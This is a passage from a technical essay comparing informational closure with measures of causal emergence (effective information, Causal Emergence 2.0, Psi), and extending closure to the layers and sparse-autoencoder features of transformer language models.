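When the effect is the next macro value, this is Kemeny and Snell's condition with interventions in place of observed transitions. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar requirement from neuroscience, called *behavioural causal consistency*. It requires micro states with the same label to lead to the same behaviour when an experimenter sets them.

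The number of molecules on the left in the Ehrenfest gas meets Woodward's condition, because it doesn't matter which molecules they are. Total cholesterol doesn't meet it, because exchanging LDL for HDL keeps the total the same but changes the risk. Y doesn't meet it either, because changing W while holding Y fixed affects Y's next value. The closure gap measures conditional irrelevance only for the micro differences that occur in the data, where W always equals Y.

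### Does the micro level leave anything for the macro level to cause?

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, argued that a macro level that supervenes on a micro level, without being identical to it, has no causal role. He was writing about mental and physical states, but his *exclusion argument* applies just as well to X and Z. Suppose the present value of Z causes the next one. The next value of Z exists only because some micro state realises it, so Z can cause that value only by causing the micro state. But the present state of X is already sufficient for the next micro state, or for its probabilities if chance plays a part. An event can have two sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment, but X and Z are not independent of each other as the bullets are, so crediting Z as well would count the same causal contribution twice.

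The argument doesn't require prediction to fail. Y has a gap of zero but no influence, and Kim in effect claims that every macro variable is like Y. Ordinary experimental practice seems to support him. To test whether one variable affects another, experimenters hold the other causes constant. But if they hold X constant, Z cannot change, so no such experiment could reveal an effect of Z.

Woodward and other *interventionists*, who take causes to be whatever makes a difference to an effect under intervention, reply that this misapplies the rule about other causes. The rule is meant for causes that can vary independently of the variable under test, as W can. An experimenter can change Y while holding W fixed, and finds that Y does nothing. But nobody can change the number of molecules on the left while every molecule stays where it is, so the lack of such an experiment is no evidence that the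 count has no effect. Every way of changing the count to a given value has the same consequences for the count's future, and specifying which molecules moved adds nothing. X and the count describe the same change in more and less detail, so they are not rival causes.

This reply works if causes are difference-makers. Someone who thinks of causation as production, such as a push or a transfer of energy, can accept all of these results and still say that the molecules do the pushing. Closure criteria can't settle that dispute, because they all concern prediction and control. But the exclusion argument applies equally to the count and to Y, even though experiments can distinguish them.

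### Which interventions does a closure claim cover?

Closure in the data does guarantee closure under intervention in one important case. Suppose that X is a Markov chain that includes every relevant cause, that every micro state occurs, and that the macro level passes the test using only its present value. All the states in a block then give the same macro forecast, so the level is strongly lumpable. No single change of state can invalidate the macro law, as long as the system runs normally afterwards. Outside this case, a claim of closure has to specify the interventions it covers:

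| Macro level | One-step gap (bits) | Swap natural micro states within a macro state | Change the macro value and redraw the micro state | Use a micro state that never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count in the Ehrenfest gas | 0 | Forecast holds | Forecast holds | No such state |
| Bit Y | 0 | Nothing to swap | Forecast holds | Forecast fails |
| Letters of the four-step cycle | 0 | Forecast fails | Forecast fails | No such state |
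| Second section's chain | 0.041 | Forecast fails | Forecast holds | No such state |

The four-step cycle is not closed under intervention, even though all its states occur naturally, because its closure depends on memory. When the chain has just reached a, the record ends in B, A, so the forecast is another A. If someone then moves the chain from a to b, the current letter is still A, but the next one is B. The forecast is wrong because the intervention has created a history that never occurs naturally, in which b follows d.

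One can change the macro value without choosing a particular micro state by drawing the micro state at random from those that normally go with the new value. Rosas and colleagues have something similar in mind when they say that one can control a closed level by setting the macro property and leaving the other details unspecified. But this is a weak test of closure. If the draw uses the stationary probabilities, the next macro value has the same probabilities, on average, as it does in the data when the present macro value is the one that was set. Every coarse-graining of a stationary Markov chain therefore passes the test for one step if the forecast uses only the present macro value. The chain in the second section passes for any number of steps despite its gap, because a random draw from block A averages over the difference between state 3, which can leave A, and states 1 and 2, which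 cannot.

The claim must also specify the distribution used for the draw. If Y is set to 1 and W is drawn from its usual values, W is 1 and the forecast of 0.9 is correct. If W is chosen by a coin toss instead, the true probability is 0.5. For the Ehrenfest count, any distribution over the arrangements with the chosen count gives the same result.

Justifying a claim about states that never occur in an undisturbed system requires either an experiment or knowledge of the system's equations. Someone who only wants to forecast the undisturbed system can ignore these states, but someone who plans to set Y or put arbitrary values into a network's neurons has to account for them.

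## Do measures of causal emergence pick out the same levels as closure?

The data-processing inequality implies that a macro level's past can't predict the macro level's future better than the micro level's past can. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a macro description can have more causal power than the micro description beneath it, which they called *causal emergence*. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because they compare the two levels under different interventions.

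### Effective information

*Effective information* (EI) is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when an experimenter sets the current state at random, with every state equally likely. *A primer on causal emergence* points out that prediction alone doesn't show influence, so the experimenter sets the state instead of only observing it.

For n states with transition probabilities $p_{ij}$, Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, give a formula equivalent to

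$$EI=\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{j}p_{ij}\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j},\qquad \bar p_j=\frac1n\sum_i p_{ij}.$$

This is the average divergence between a row of the transition matrix and the average row. It is zero when all the rows are the same, and its maximum is $\log_2 n$, reached when each state leads with certainty to a different next state.

In the standard example, states 1, 2 and 3 each move to any of those three states with equal probability, and state 4 never changes. The average row gives each state probability 1/4 and has an entropy of 2 bits. The first three rows have entropies of 1.58 bits each and the last has zero, for an average of 1.19 bits. EI is the difference, 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into A and call the fourth B, each macro state always leads to itself, and EI is 1 bit. Under the 2013 theory, a system shows causal emergence if, of all possible coarse-grainings,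 the one with the highest EI is coarser than the micro level.

The merged level is also closed, since the three states in A have identical rows. In this example the two criteria agree.

### Why the number goes up

Setting the four micro states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, and both levels then carry 0.81 bits about their next state. Setting A and B equally often gives each of the first three micro states probability 1/6 and the fourth 1/2, and both levels then carry 1 bit. By the data-processing inequality, the macro level of any system can't carry more information than the micro level under the same weights. EI rises only because merging states changes how often the experimenter sets each micro state.

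The same thing happens in the second section's chain with a closure gap of 0.041 bits, where the level isn't closed:

| How often the experimenter sets each state | Information about the next state, micro (bits) | Information about the next state, macro (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All four micro states equally often | 0.577 | 0.536 |
| A and B equally often | 0.684 | 0.657 |

The first row also describes the undisturbed chain, which visits its four states equally often. The micro level has the higher value in both rows. But the EI comparison uses the micro value from the first row (0.577) and the macro value from the second (0.657), so it indicates causal emergence.

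Choosing a level by its EI can lead to poor forecasts. Take

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4&0\\0.5&0.3&0.2\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Merging states 1 and 2 raises EI from 0.73 bits at the micro level to 0.76 bits, the highest of any grouping. The macro law averages over the two merged states, so it gives a 10% chance of leaving the pair at each step, although the chain can leave only from state 2. If the chain starts in either state with equal probability, the macro law gives a probability of 0.12 that it will still be in the pair after 20 steps. The true probability is 0.19, because chains that stay in the pair are more often in state 1. Liu and Zhang point out that maximizing EI ignores the closure defect, and that later work also requires macro states to predict the micro states to a set accuracy.

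### Closed levels that lose effective information

Suppose a system consists of two independent bits that always keep their values. The first bit meets every closure criterion, since its value predicts its future perfectly. But it does not show causal emergence in the 2013 sense, because its EI is 1 bit, while the EI of the full four-state system is 2 bits.

The count of molecules in the Ehrenfest gas loses much more. With 40 molecules and an even chance that one moves at each step, EI is about 36 bits at the micro level, since the experimenter's choice of arrangement almost determines the next arrangement. For the count, EI is about 4 bits and can't exceed $\log_2 41$, or about 5.4 bits. EI is therefore higher at the micro level, although *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2024 survey, calls statistical mechanics a typical theory of causal emergence because thermodynamic laws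 are simple and exact while molecules seem to move at random.

The number of states accounts for part of the difference. Dividing EI by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states, gives the *effectiveness*, which lies between 0 and 1. Published accounts differ on whether to compare EI or effectiveness. *Flickering Emergences* describes the theory in terms of effectiveness, and *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) also reports normalised values. In Dewhurst's example, seven states mix uniformly and an eighth is fixed. The normalised value of 0.18 corresponds to an EI of 0.54 bits.

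| Macro level | Closed? | EI, micro to macro (bits) | Effectiveness, micro to macro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard example, three states merged | Yes | 0.81 to 1 | 0.41 to 1 |
| Second section's chain | No | 0.58 to 0.66 | 0.29 to 0.66 |
| First section's chain, alternating A and B | Yes | 1 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
| One of two noiseless bits | Yes | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Count in the Ehrenfest gas | Yes | 36.3 to 4.0 | 0.91 to 0.75 |

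Neither version of the measure tracks closure. Both give a favorable score to the one level in the table that isn't closed, and both score the Ehrenfest count lower than its molecules.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaced the first theory mainly because it depended on setting states uniformly at random and because it picked out a single best scale, even though a brain or a computer seems to work at several.

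Hoel also argues that EI underestimates emergence. Suppose eight states are split into two blocks of four, and each state is equally likely to move to any state in its own block. EI is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, so there is no emergence under the first theory, although the macro level is perfectly predictable and the micro level is noisy. In the standard example, EI is higher at the macro level only because the blocks have different sizes. If we replace its fixed state with three states that mix uniformly among themselves, the micro EI rises to 1 bit and the emergence disappears. Hoel attributes the underestimate to the factor $\log_2 n$ in EI, which penalizes any reduction in the number of states.

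The new theory starts from two properties of a transition from a cause c to an effect e. *Sufficiency* is the probability that e follows c. *Necessity* is one minus the probability that e would occur if the system had been in some other state:

$$\text{suff}=P(e\mid c),\qquad \text{nec}=1-P(e\mid \text{not }c).$$

Hoel calls these the causal primitives, because an earlier comparison found that more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics and psychology are built from them. In his thermostat example, the room's temperature is necessary for a reading of 20°C, but the exact state of every particle in the room isn't, since countless other arrangements give the same reading.

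The score for a whole level is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1, with both averages taken over the level's transitions. The micro level of the standard example has a sufficiency of 0.50 and a necessity of 0.83, so its score is 0.33. The macro level scores 1. Hoel also uses a version based on entropy, which replaces sufficiency with *determinism* (how far the rows are from random) and necessity with *specificity* (how evenly the effects are spread over the states). This second score equals the effectiveness.

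The theory then follows a path from the micro level to increasingly coarse levels and assigns each level its gain in effectiveness over the one before. In the standard example, one path first merges states 1 and 2, which raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 0.58, a gain of 0.17. It then adds state 3 to the merged group, which raises effectiveness to 1, a gain of 0.42. The total gain of 0.59 is the system's causal emergence.

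*Emergent complexity* measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path. If $p_i$ is the share of the total gain that comes from step i, then

$$EC=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

The two steps here have shares of 0.29 and 0.71, which gives an emergent complexity of 0.87 bits out of a possible 1. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel 2026) compares two systems with eight states, both reduced to two blocks of four. In the first, all the members of a block behave alike, most of the gain comes at the last step, and emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. Hoel calls such systems top-heavy. In the second, one state in each block behaves differently from the rest, intermediate levels contribute more, and emergent complexity is 2.56 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for a path with six steps. The 2025 preprint gave 2.07 bits for the second system, so values from the two versions may not be comparable.

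A single path leaves out most possible levels. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory to all coarse-grainings. They find that even simple systems have a hierarchy of contributing levels, usually a small fraction of all the coarse-grainings, and that one can design systems with a chosen pattern of emergence.

### Closure as an entry requirement

Causal Emergence 2.0 uses a closure test only to decide which levels may appear on a path. Hoel starts the chain in every possible state, compares the micro and macro forecasts over the next five steps, and discards the macro level if they differ. This is in effect a test for strong lumpability. It excludes the second section's chain, which qualified under the first theory, and the three-state chain with the bad 20-step forecast. It would also exclude the four-step cycle with letters A, A, B, B, which is closed only if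 forecasts use past letters as well as the current one.

Closure alone does not make a level causally emergent on these measures. Hoel argues that lumpability and causal closure identify valid compressions of a system but do not show that the compressed level contributes anything. One of the two noiseless bits, for example, is closed but has no gain. The scores also exclude closed levels that are pure noise, such as the coin tosses in the first section's chain, which have an effectiveness of zero. Liu and Zhang make the same distinction in their general definition of emergence, where closure can serve as a condition on the coarse-graining, but some chosen property must also improve.

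But the result can depend on which version of the score one uses. In Hoel's simulations, with up to 100 states, the two versions rose and fell together. For the Ehrenfest count with 40 molecules, they move in opposite directions. From the micro level to the count, the version based on sufficiency and necessity rises from 0.26 to 0.40, while the version based on entropy falls from 0.91 to 0.75, so the count is causally emergent only by the first. At the micro level, the chance of any one arrangement following another is low, which keeps sufficiency low. Yet the uncertainty about the next arrangement is only 3.7 bits out of a possible 40, which counts as almost no noise in the entropy version.

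Searching all the levels is impractical for large systems, so Hoel adapts a shortcut from Jiang Zhang and co-authors that uses the singular values of the transition matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. The shortcut drops the largest value, then subtracts the average of the remaining values from the largest of them. In the standard example the values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, which matches the rise in sufficiency plus necessity from 0.33 to 1. The shortcut requires only the micro matrix, but it doesn't identify which states to merge.

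### Comparing a whole with its parts

Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and co-authors proposed a different account in 2020, based on whether a macro variable has predictive power that none of the system's parts has separately. It uses *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information that several sources carry about a target into three kinds. Information is redundant if each source provides it, unique if only one does, and *synergistic* if it is available only from several sources together. For example, the parity of two fair bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Neither bit alone provides any information about the parity, but the pair determines it.

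A full decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable, because the number of terms explodes with the number of parts. In practice researchers use a simpler quantity. For a macro variable V and parts $X^1,\dots,X^n$, it is

$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(X^i_t;V_{t+1}).$$

If Ψ is positive, V predicts its own future better than the parts' separate contributions do when added together, and V is causally emergent on this account. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) lists two further criteria. *Downward causation* requires V to predict the next state of some part better than the present parts do separately. *Causal decoupling* requires Ψ to be positive and V to carry no information about the next state of any single part.

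Suppose two bits are redrawn at every step so that their parity never changes. The current parity perfectly predicts the next parity, while neither bit alone gives any information about it, so Ψ is 1 bit. The parity also gives no information about the next value of either bit alone, so it is causally decoupled. If the current parity instead determined the next value of the first bit, and the second bit were drawn at random, the parity would meet the criterion for downward causation.

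The parity of the redrawn bits is also closed, but Ψ can be positive without closure. For example, we can add a third bit, drawn afresh at each step, that is 1 with probability 0.1, and make the parity of the first two flip at the next step whenever the third bit is 1. The parity now carries 0.53 bits about its next value. Each of the three bits alone still carries none. Even the third bit only determines whether the parity will flip, which doesn't help predict the next parity without knowing the current one. So Ψ is 0.53 bits and the parity counts as emergent. But an observer who sees all three bits knows the next parity for certain, so the closure gap is the remaining 0.47 bits.

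The accounts disagree because they compare the macro variable with different opponents. Ψ compares it with the parts taken one at a time, while closure compares it with the whole micro state. One can define a stricter Ψ that subtracts the information in every group of k parts. When k equals n there is only one group, the whole system, and Ψ becomes

$$I(V_t;V_{t+1})-I(X_t;V_{t+1})=-I(X_t;V_{t+1}\mid V_t).$$

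This score is the negative of the one-step closure gap, computed from present values. It is never positive, so no variable is emergent by this strictest comparison, and a variable that scores zero is closed.

A closed variable may also fail the ordinary test. For example, if a system consists of two noiseless bits and the variable is one of them, Ψ is zero because the variable is itself a part of the system and predicts its next value no better than that part does. The Ehrenfest count passes both tests. With 40 molecules, the count carries about 2.2 bits of information about its next value, while the molecules separately provide about 0.7 bits in total.

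### Correcting for shared information

Ψ subtracts redundant information once for every part that holds it, and this can hide synergy. Suppose each of n parts holds a copy of one unchanging bit and a private bit of its own, and the private bits are redrawn at each step in a way that keeps their parity fixed. A macro variable consisting of the shared bit and the parity carries 2 bits of information about its own future. Each part alone predicts only the shared bit, so Ψ subtracts 1 bit per part and equals 2 − n. With ten parts, Ψ is −8, although the parity is still synergistic.

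Sas and colleagues add the excess back in stages. The first correction is

$$\Psi^{(1)}_{\text{corrected}}=\Psi+(n-1)\,R,$$

where R is the information that every part provides about the macro future. In the example R is 1 bit, and the corrected value is 1 bit for any number of parts, which is exactly the parity. Later stages correct for information that smaller groups share. Each stage makes the estimate more sensitive but requires more calculation, so a researcher can stop when the cost becomes too high. The researcher also has to choose a definition of redundancy, for which there are several proposals. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any one part provides.

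The researchers tested the method on a standard simulation of flocking, in which ten birds steer towards the centre of the flock, line up with their neighbours and avoid collisions. They ran 20 simulations at each of three strengths of avoidance. With no avoidance, the birds circle rigidly and much of their information should be redundant. With strong avoidance, they move almost at random. With intermediate avoidance, the flock resembles a real one, and the researchers expected a balance of redundancy and synergy. They report that the corrected measures detected emergence in both simulated and real flocking data. The correction matters most for large systems with a lot of redundancy, where a negative result from the original Ψ is weak evidence that a variable isn't emergent.

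Yang and colleagues remove redundancy by intervening to set every part independently and uniformly at random, so that the parts share no information and none is counted twice. The synergy is then the EI of all the parts together minus the sum of their separate EIs, and it is never negative. But in a system whose parts normally hold copies of the same bit, this procedure makes the copies disagree, so the measurement describes how the system responds to states it may never enter by itself.

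### Does a higher score mean more causation?

Dewhurst doubts that EI measures causal power. Anyone who intervenes on a macro state also changes the micro state that realises it, so the physical process is the same whichever level we describe. A coarser description can make the outcome easier to predict because we have chosen to treat many outcomes as equivalent, but it doesn't change the system. On this view causal emergence is epistemic, in that it identifies descriptions that are useful for prediction and control. Dewhurst compares these to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called real patterns, regularities that a higher-level description captures more efficiently than a complete list of details. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar complaint about one of Hoel's essays. In a comment reproduced in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he said that the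 most orthodox reductionist would find little in the essay to disagree with.

Hoel accepts that the macro levels in all his examples are reducible to micro levels, but replies that the gain in sufficiency and necessity is still real. It arises because many micro states can realise the same macro state, so a cause may reliably produce the macro state even when chance determines the exact micro state. The first theory placed causation at the macro level instead of the micro level, which Hoel now finds counterintuitive, whereas in the second each level adds its own contribution. This answers the worry that the macro level displaces the micro level, but not Dewhurst's objection that a more reliable relation between coarser events may involve no extra causal power.

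Other critics object to the uniform interventions. A system's states don't occur equally often in nature, and averaging equally over the micro states in a block can mix opposite effects, as with the two kinds of cholesterol. Hoel replies that the weights at a macro level shouldn't depend on the number of micro states beneath it. Otherwise, to judge whether a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight its positions by their numbers of atoms. He also shows that there are gains under the second theory when both levels use naturally occurring weights. *Consilience in Causation* reports that causal emergence appears with more than a dozen measures of causation under various assumptions, and that EI is the most conservative of them.

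These results rebut the claim that emergence depends entirely on uniform weights, but they don't show that the macro level carries more information. In Hoel's system of two blocks of four states, natural weights give 1 bit of information at both levels. Effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1 because the divisor falls from $\log_2 8=3$ to $\log_2 2=1$. Sufficiency rises from 1/4 to 1 because it is easier to guarantee landing somewhere in a block than landing on a particular state. Dewhurst asked whether increases like these count as stronger causation.

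Hoel in turn objects to measures that use mutual information from natural data, including Ψ and dynamical independence. In a ring of gates that each copy the previous one, the mutual information depends on how varied the starting states are, even though every gate is always necessary and sufficient for the next. The objection is fair if we read such measures causally, since the bit Y in the previous section had a closure gap of zero but no influence on its own future. It does not apply when we use them to forecast an undisturbed system, because the natural frequencies are then the right weights.

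The theories also differ about deterministic systems. Closure doesn't need noise at the micro level. In the theory of causal emergence, though, if every micro state leads with certainty to a different next state, the micro level already has the maximum score and no coarse-graining can improve on it. Hoel replies that scientific models almost always contain noise or several causes with a common effect, and that only a model of the entire universe could avoid both.

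| Measure | What it asks | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure gap | Does the micro past improve forecasts of the macro future? | Data from both levels, or the micro law and its natural weights | Whether the level does anything, and what happens in states that never occur naturally |
| Effective information | Which grouping tells us most about the next state when we set its states equally often? | Transition probabilities from every state, and a search over groupings | Failures of closure, and closed levels with few states |
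| Causal Emergence 2.0 | How much do sufficiency and necessity rise from level to level? | The same probabilities, and a path of lumpable levels | Levels closed only through memory, and closed levels of noiseless systems |
| Ψ | Does a macro variable predict itself better than its parts do separately? | Time series of the parts, and a macro variable chosen in advance | Predictive information in groups of parts, and synergy hidden by redundancy |

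## How can closure be defined for the layers and sparse features of a neural network?

Measuring a closure gap requires either records of both levels or an exact law for the micro level. A neural network's engineers can have both the records and the law, because they can read every activation and compute every update. They still have to decide what counts as a state, a time step and a coarse-graining.

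### Transformers and their features

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of numbers. It then updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention* copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

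A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train to rewrite one of these vectors, h, as a few active features, and then to rebuild it from them:

$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}+e.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and z lists the features' strengths. The function φ sets most entries of z to zero, for example by keeping only the largest ones. The *error* e is the part of the vector that the features do not reconstruct.

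z is a coarse-graining of h because the encoder is a function. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses autoencoders for a Gemma model. They have about 16,000 features for vectors of 2,304 numbers, and roughly 100 features are active at a time. The values of 100 active features put at most 100 linear conditions on the vector, so the vector can change in at least 2,204 directions without altering any feature, as long as the change is too small to switch on an inactive one.

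A *transcoder* has the same form, but researchers train it to predict the output of part of the network from that part's input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. Its features $a^k$ read the residual stream at layer k and contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to \ell}a^{k}.$$

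A transcoder's error is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction of it. A small error doesn't establish closure, because the residual stream also carries the unrecorded part of the vector past the MLP, and the next layer's encoder may pick it up.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back in and keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, so the corrected model reproduces every activation on that prompt. But nothing in the model explains the errors, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that terms of this kind contain "everything else". With an autoencoder, z and e together determine h, so a description that includes both is equivalent to the micro state. Such a description is always closed, so a test of closure has to use the features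 alone.

### Depth, token position or training step

There are three natural choices for the time step:

| Step of time | Micro state | What determines the next state | Same rule at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Residual stream at all token positions | That layer's weights | No |
| One token | Stored activations for all tokens read so far | The weights and the next token | Yes, but the state grows |
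| One training update | All the weights | The training data and learning rule | Yes, if the data and settings stay fixed |

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove an exact criterion for closure during training in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*. A set of macro variables is closed when all weight settings that give the same macro values also give the same rates of change for those values. This is the deterministic, continuous-time counterpart of Kemeny and Snell's condition.

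Their smallest example has two weights, a and w, an output u = aw and a target of 2. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) both give an output of 1, but training initially raises the output at a rate of 2 from the first setting and 4.25 from the second. The output alone is therefore not closed. Adding the variable $K=a^2+w^2$ closes the system:

$$\dot u=-K(u-2),\qquad \dot K=-4u(u-2).$$

Replacing two weights with two macro variables does not simplify the description, however. Wang and colleagues do simplify a network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters, reproducing its training with 15 averages over neurons. The outputs agree to about 13 decimal places, as long as no neuron switches on or off for any of the three training inputs. The 15 averages determine the network's output only on those inputs. For a subfamily of these networks, Wang and colleagues show that a smooth macro state would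 need at least two thirds as many variables as there are parameters to determine the output for every possible input.

If we treat position in the text as time, each step brings in a token from outside the macro level. A fair test would then give both forecasters the incoming token, as Barnett and Seth do for systems with an environment. If we treat depth as time instead, nothing new comes in after the text enters the first layer, and the state stays the same size throughout. Depth is the main case here for these reasons, and because a model computes one set of features from another in that order.

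### The condition for a layer

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream at all token positions as it enters layer ℓ, and let $F_\ell$ be the update that the layer makes, so that $h_{\ell+1}=F_\ell(h_\ell)$. Let $f_\ell$ be the encoder for that layer's features, applied at every position. The features are closed across the layer if some function $G_\ell$ satisfies

$$f_{\ell+1}\big(F_\ell(h)\big)=G_\ell\big(f_\ell(h)\big)$$

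for every activation h that the claim covers. In other words, two activations with the same features must lead to the same features at the next layer, whatever else differs between them.

Suppose an activation has two entries, u and v, the only feature is max(0, u), and the layer adds max(0, v − 1) to u. When u is 1, the feature stays at 1 if v is 0.5 but rises to 3 if v is 3. The feature isn't closed, because its next value depends on v as well as on its current value. But if v never exceeds 1 on natural text, the feature is closed there, and closure fails only when an experimenter sets v above 1. A claim of closure therefore has to specify which activations it covers.

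The macro state has to include all token positions because attention moves information between them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how an active feature adds its direction to the residual stream at its position, which the next layer's attention heads read after normalisation. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, which includes the error. Suppose the features account for a part of length 4 and the error for a perpendicular part of length 3. The whole vector then has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 reduces the features' part to 0.8, compared with 1 if there were no error. So the error can weaken every feature, even if no later component reads the error's direction.

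Closure depends on the encoders at both ends of the layer. If the second encoder always returned zero, any features would be closed across the layer, since there would be nothing to predict. Sharkey and colleagues point out that autoencoders break down a network's activations, not the mechanisms that act on them. Two autoencoders can each describe their own layer well even if the features of one don't determine those of the other. The condition above directly tests whether they do.

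### Why the earlier theorems need care

A Markov chain uses the same transition matrix at every step, whereas each layer of a transformer has its own weights and usually its own dictionary of features. Rosas and colleagues assume discrete values and statistics that don't change over time, and leave other cases to future work. Their theorems about causal states therefore don't apply across layers in their current form.

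The layerwise condition allows the rule to change from layer to layer. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) makes the same point about coarse-grained dynamics in general, where closure can hold at every step even if the law differs between steps. If features are closed across layer 5 and across layer 6, then applying $G_5$ and then $G_6$ predicts the features after both. For discrete features, the gap over several layers is at most the sum of the gaps for the individual layers, which replaces the earlier bound of L times the one-step gap. A result for one layer implies nothing about the next, so an experimenter has to test each layer separately.

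A second difficulty is that the general definition of informational closure allows the macro forecaster to use the whole macro past. In a transformer, the first layer's features may be enough to identify every token in the text, and the tokens determine all later activations. Even arbitrary features at later layers would then be closed, because the forecaster could in principle work out the text and run the model. The condition above prevents this by allowing the forecaster only the present layer's features. Cross-layer transcoders are a compromise, since they predict each MLP output from the features at all layers up to that point, but only through a fixed weighted sum.

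### A forward pass has no noise

A *forward pass*, in which the model runs a text through its layers, is deterministic. (Many models sample the next token at random, but only after the last layer.) As Rosas notes, a deterministic system becomes a Markov process when its starting state is random. Here the starting state is the text, so the probabilities in the closure gap come entirely from the choice of texts. The same features could have a small gap on arithmetic problems and a large one on legal contracts.

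As in any deterministic system, the gap is the uncertainty that the features at one layer leave about the features at the next. Suppose that 1,000 texts have the same features at one layer, after rounding, and that one feature at the next layer is active for 300 of them. Given the rounded features, that feature's activity has an entropy of 0.88 bits, all of which counts towards the gap.

Unless the feature values are rounded, the gap is nearly useless as a measure. In any finite collection, two texts will almost never have exactly the same feature values at every position. The values then identify the text, so a lookup table can give the next features without error and the measured gap is zero, even for features chosen at random.

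If we instead treat activations as continuous random variables, the gap can be infinite. Suppose a feature's next value is its present value plus 0.1w, where w is a hidden quantity with a standard normal distribution, independent of the features. Someone who sees the full activation knows w to infinitely many decimal places, so the gap is infinite. It would still be infinite if the coefficient were a millionth. Experimenters therefore need measures that reflect how much the hidden part affects the features.

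### Four workable measures

One option is to record only whether each next-layer feature is active, which limits the entropy to 1 bit per feature. Only the features being predicted should be rounded this way, not the features used to predict them. Suppose a feature doubles from one layer to the next and counts as active above 1. Then 0.4 becomes 0.8, which is still inactive, while 0.6 becomes 1.2, which is active. Since 0.4 and 0.6 both round to inactive, the rounded value doesn't determine the outcome, although the exact value does. Rounding both layers would therefore create a gap where there was none.

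Another is to add noise to the recorded values. In the example with w, adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to the next feature value gives a gap of

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{0.1^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\text{ bits}.$$

This is 0.5 bits when σ is 0.1 and 3.3 bits when σ is 0.01. The number has no meaning without σ, and it changes if someone rescales the feature while keeping σ fixed. It is useful for comparing two descriptions of the same quantity under the same noise.

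Measuring prediction error on new texts avoids this arbitrary choice. An experimenter trains one predictor to forecast the next layer's features from the present features, and a second predictor of the same design to forecast them from the full activation. The full activation determines the next layer's features, so any error in the second predictor's forecasts comes from its design or training. If both predictors do badly, the experiment provides little evidence about closure. If only the first does badly, the present features probably leave out something that the layer uses. The comparison is imperfect because a predictor may learn more easily from one kind of input than from the other.

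These errors should also be compared with those of a simple baseline, such as copying the present activation unchanged. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, treated depth as time in a 36-layer model, Qwen2.5-3B, and fitted one linear rule to all its layers. On exam questions from 57 subjects, the rule predicted each next activation with an average error of about 18% of the activation's size. On five of those subjects, the rule's error was 19%, compared with 24.5% for copying, so much of its accuracy comes from the residual stream changing slowly. Kayal and Dashti studied full activations, so their result concerns linearity and not closure, but features that persist from layer to layer would make predictions look accurate for the same reason. The averages also hide differences between layers. The linear rule explained about 99% of the variance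 in the middle layers, 73% at the last layer and none at the first.

The fourth measure is the effect on the model's output. An experimenter replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction from the features, runs the remaining layers as usual, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities. This shows whether the information lost in reconstruction matters for what the model writes, but not whether the features are closed. A single feature that is always zero is perfectly closed, yet using it to reconstruct the activation would ruin the output. The part of an activation that the features miss might also change many features at the next layer without affecting the next token.

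### Hopfield networks as an exact case

In the Hopfield networks of the second section, the overlaps between the network's state and its stored patterns act as features. The neurons' inputs are the sum of the patterns, each multiplied by its overlap, just as an autoencoder's decoder sums directions multiplied by strengths. The weight matrix W sends any part of the state perpendicular to all the patterns to zero. Each neuron then switches on with probability (1 + tanh βI)/2, where I is its input and β controls the amount of noise. Because the overlaps determine every input, closure is exact for the weights Rosas and colleagues use, which also connect each neuron to itself.

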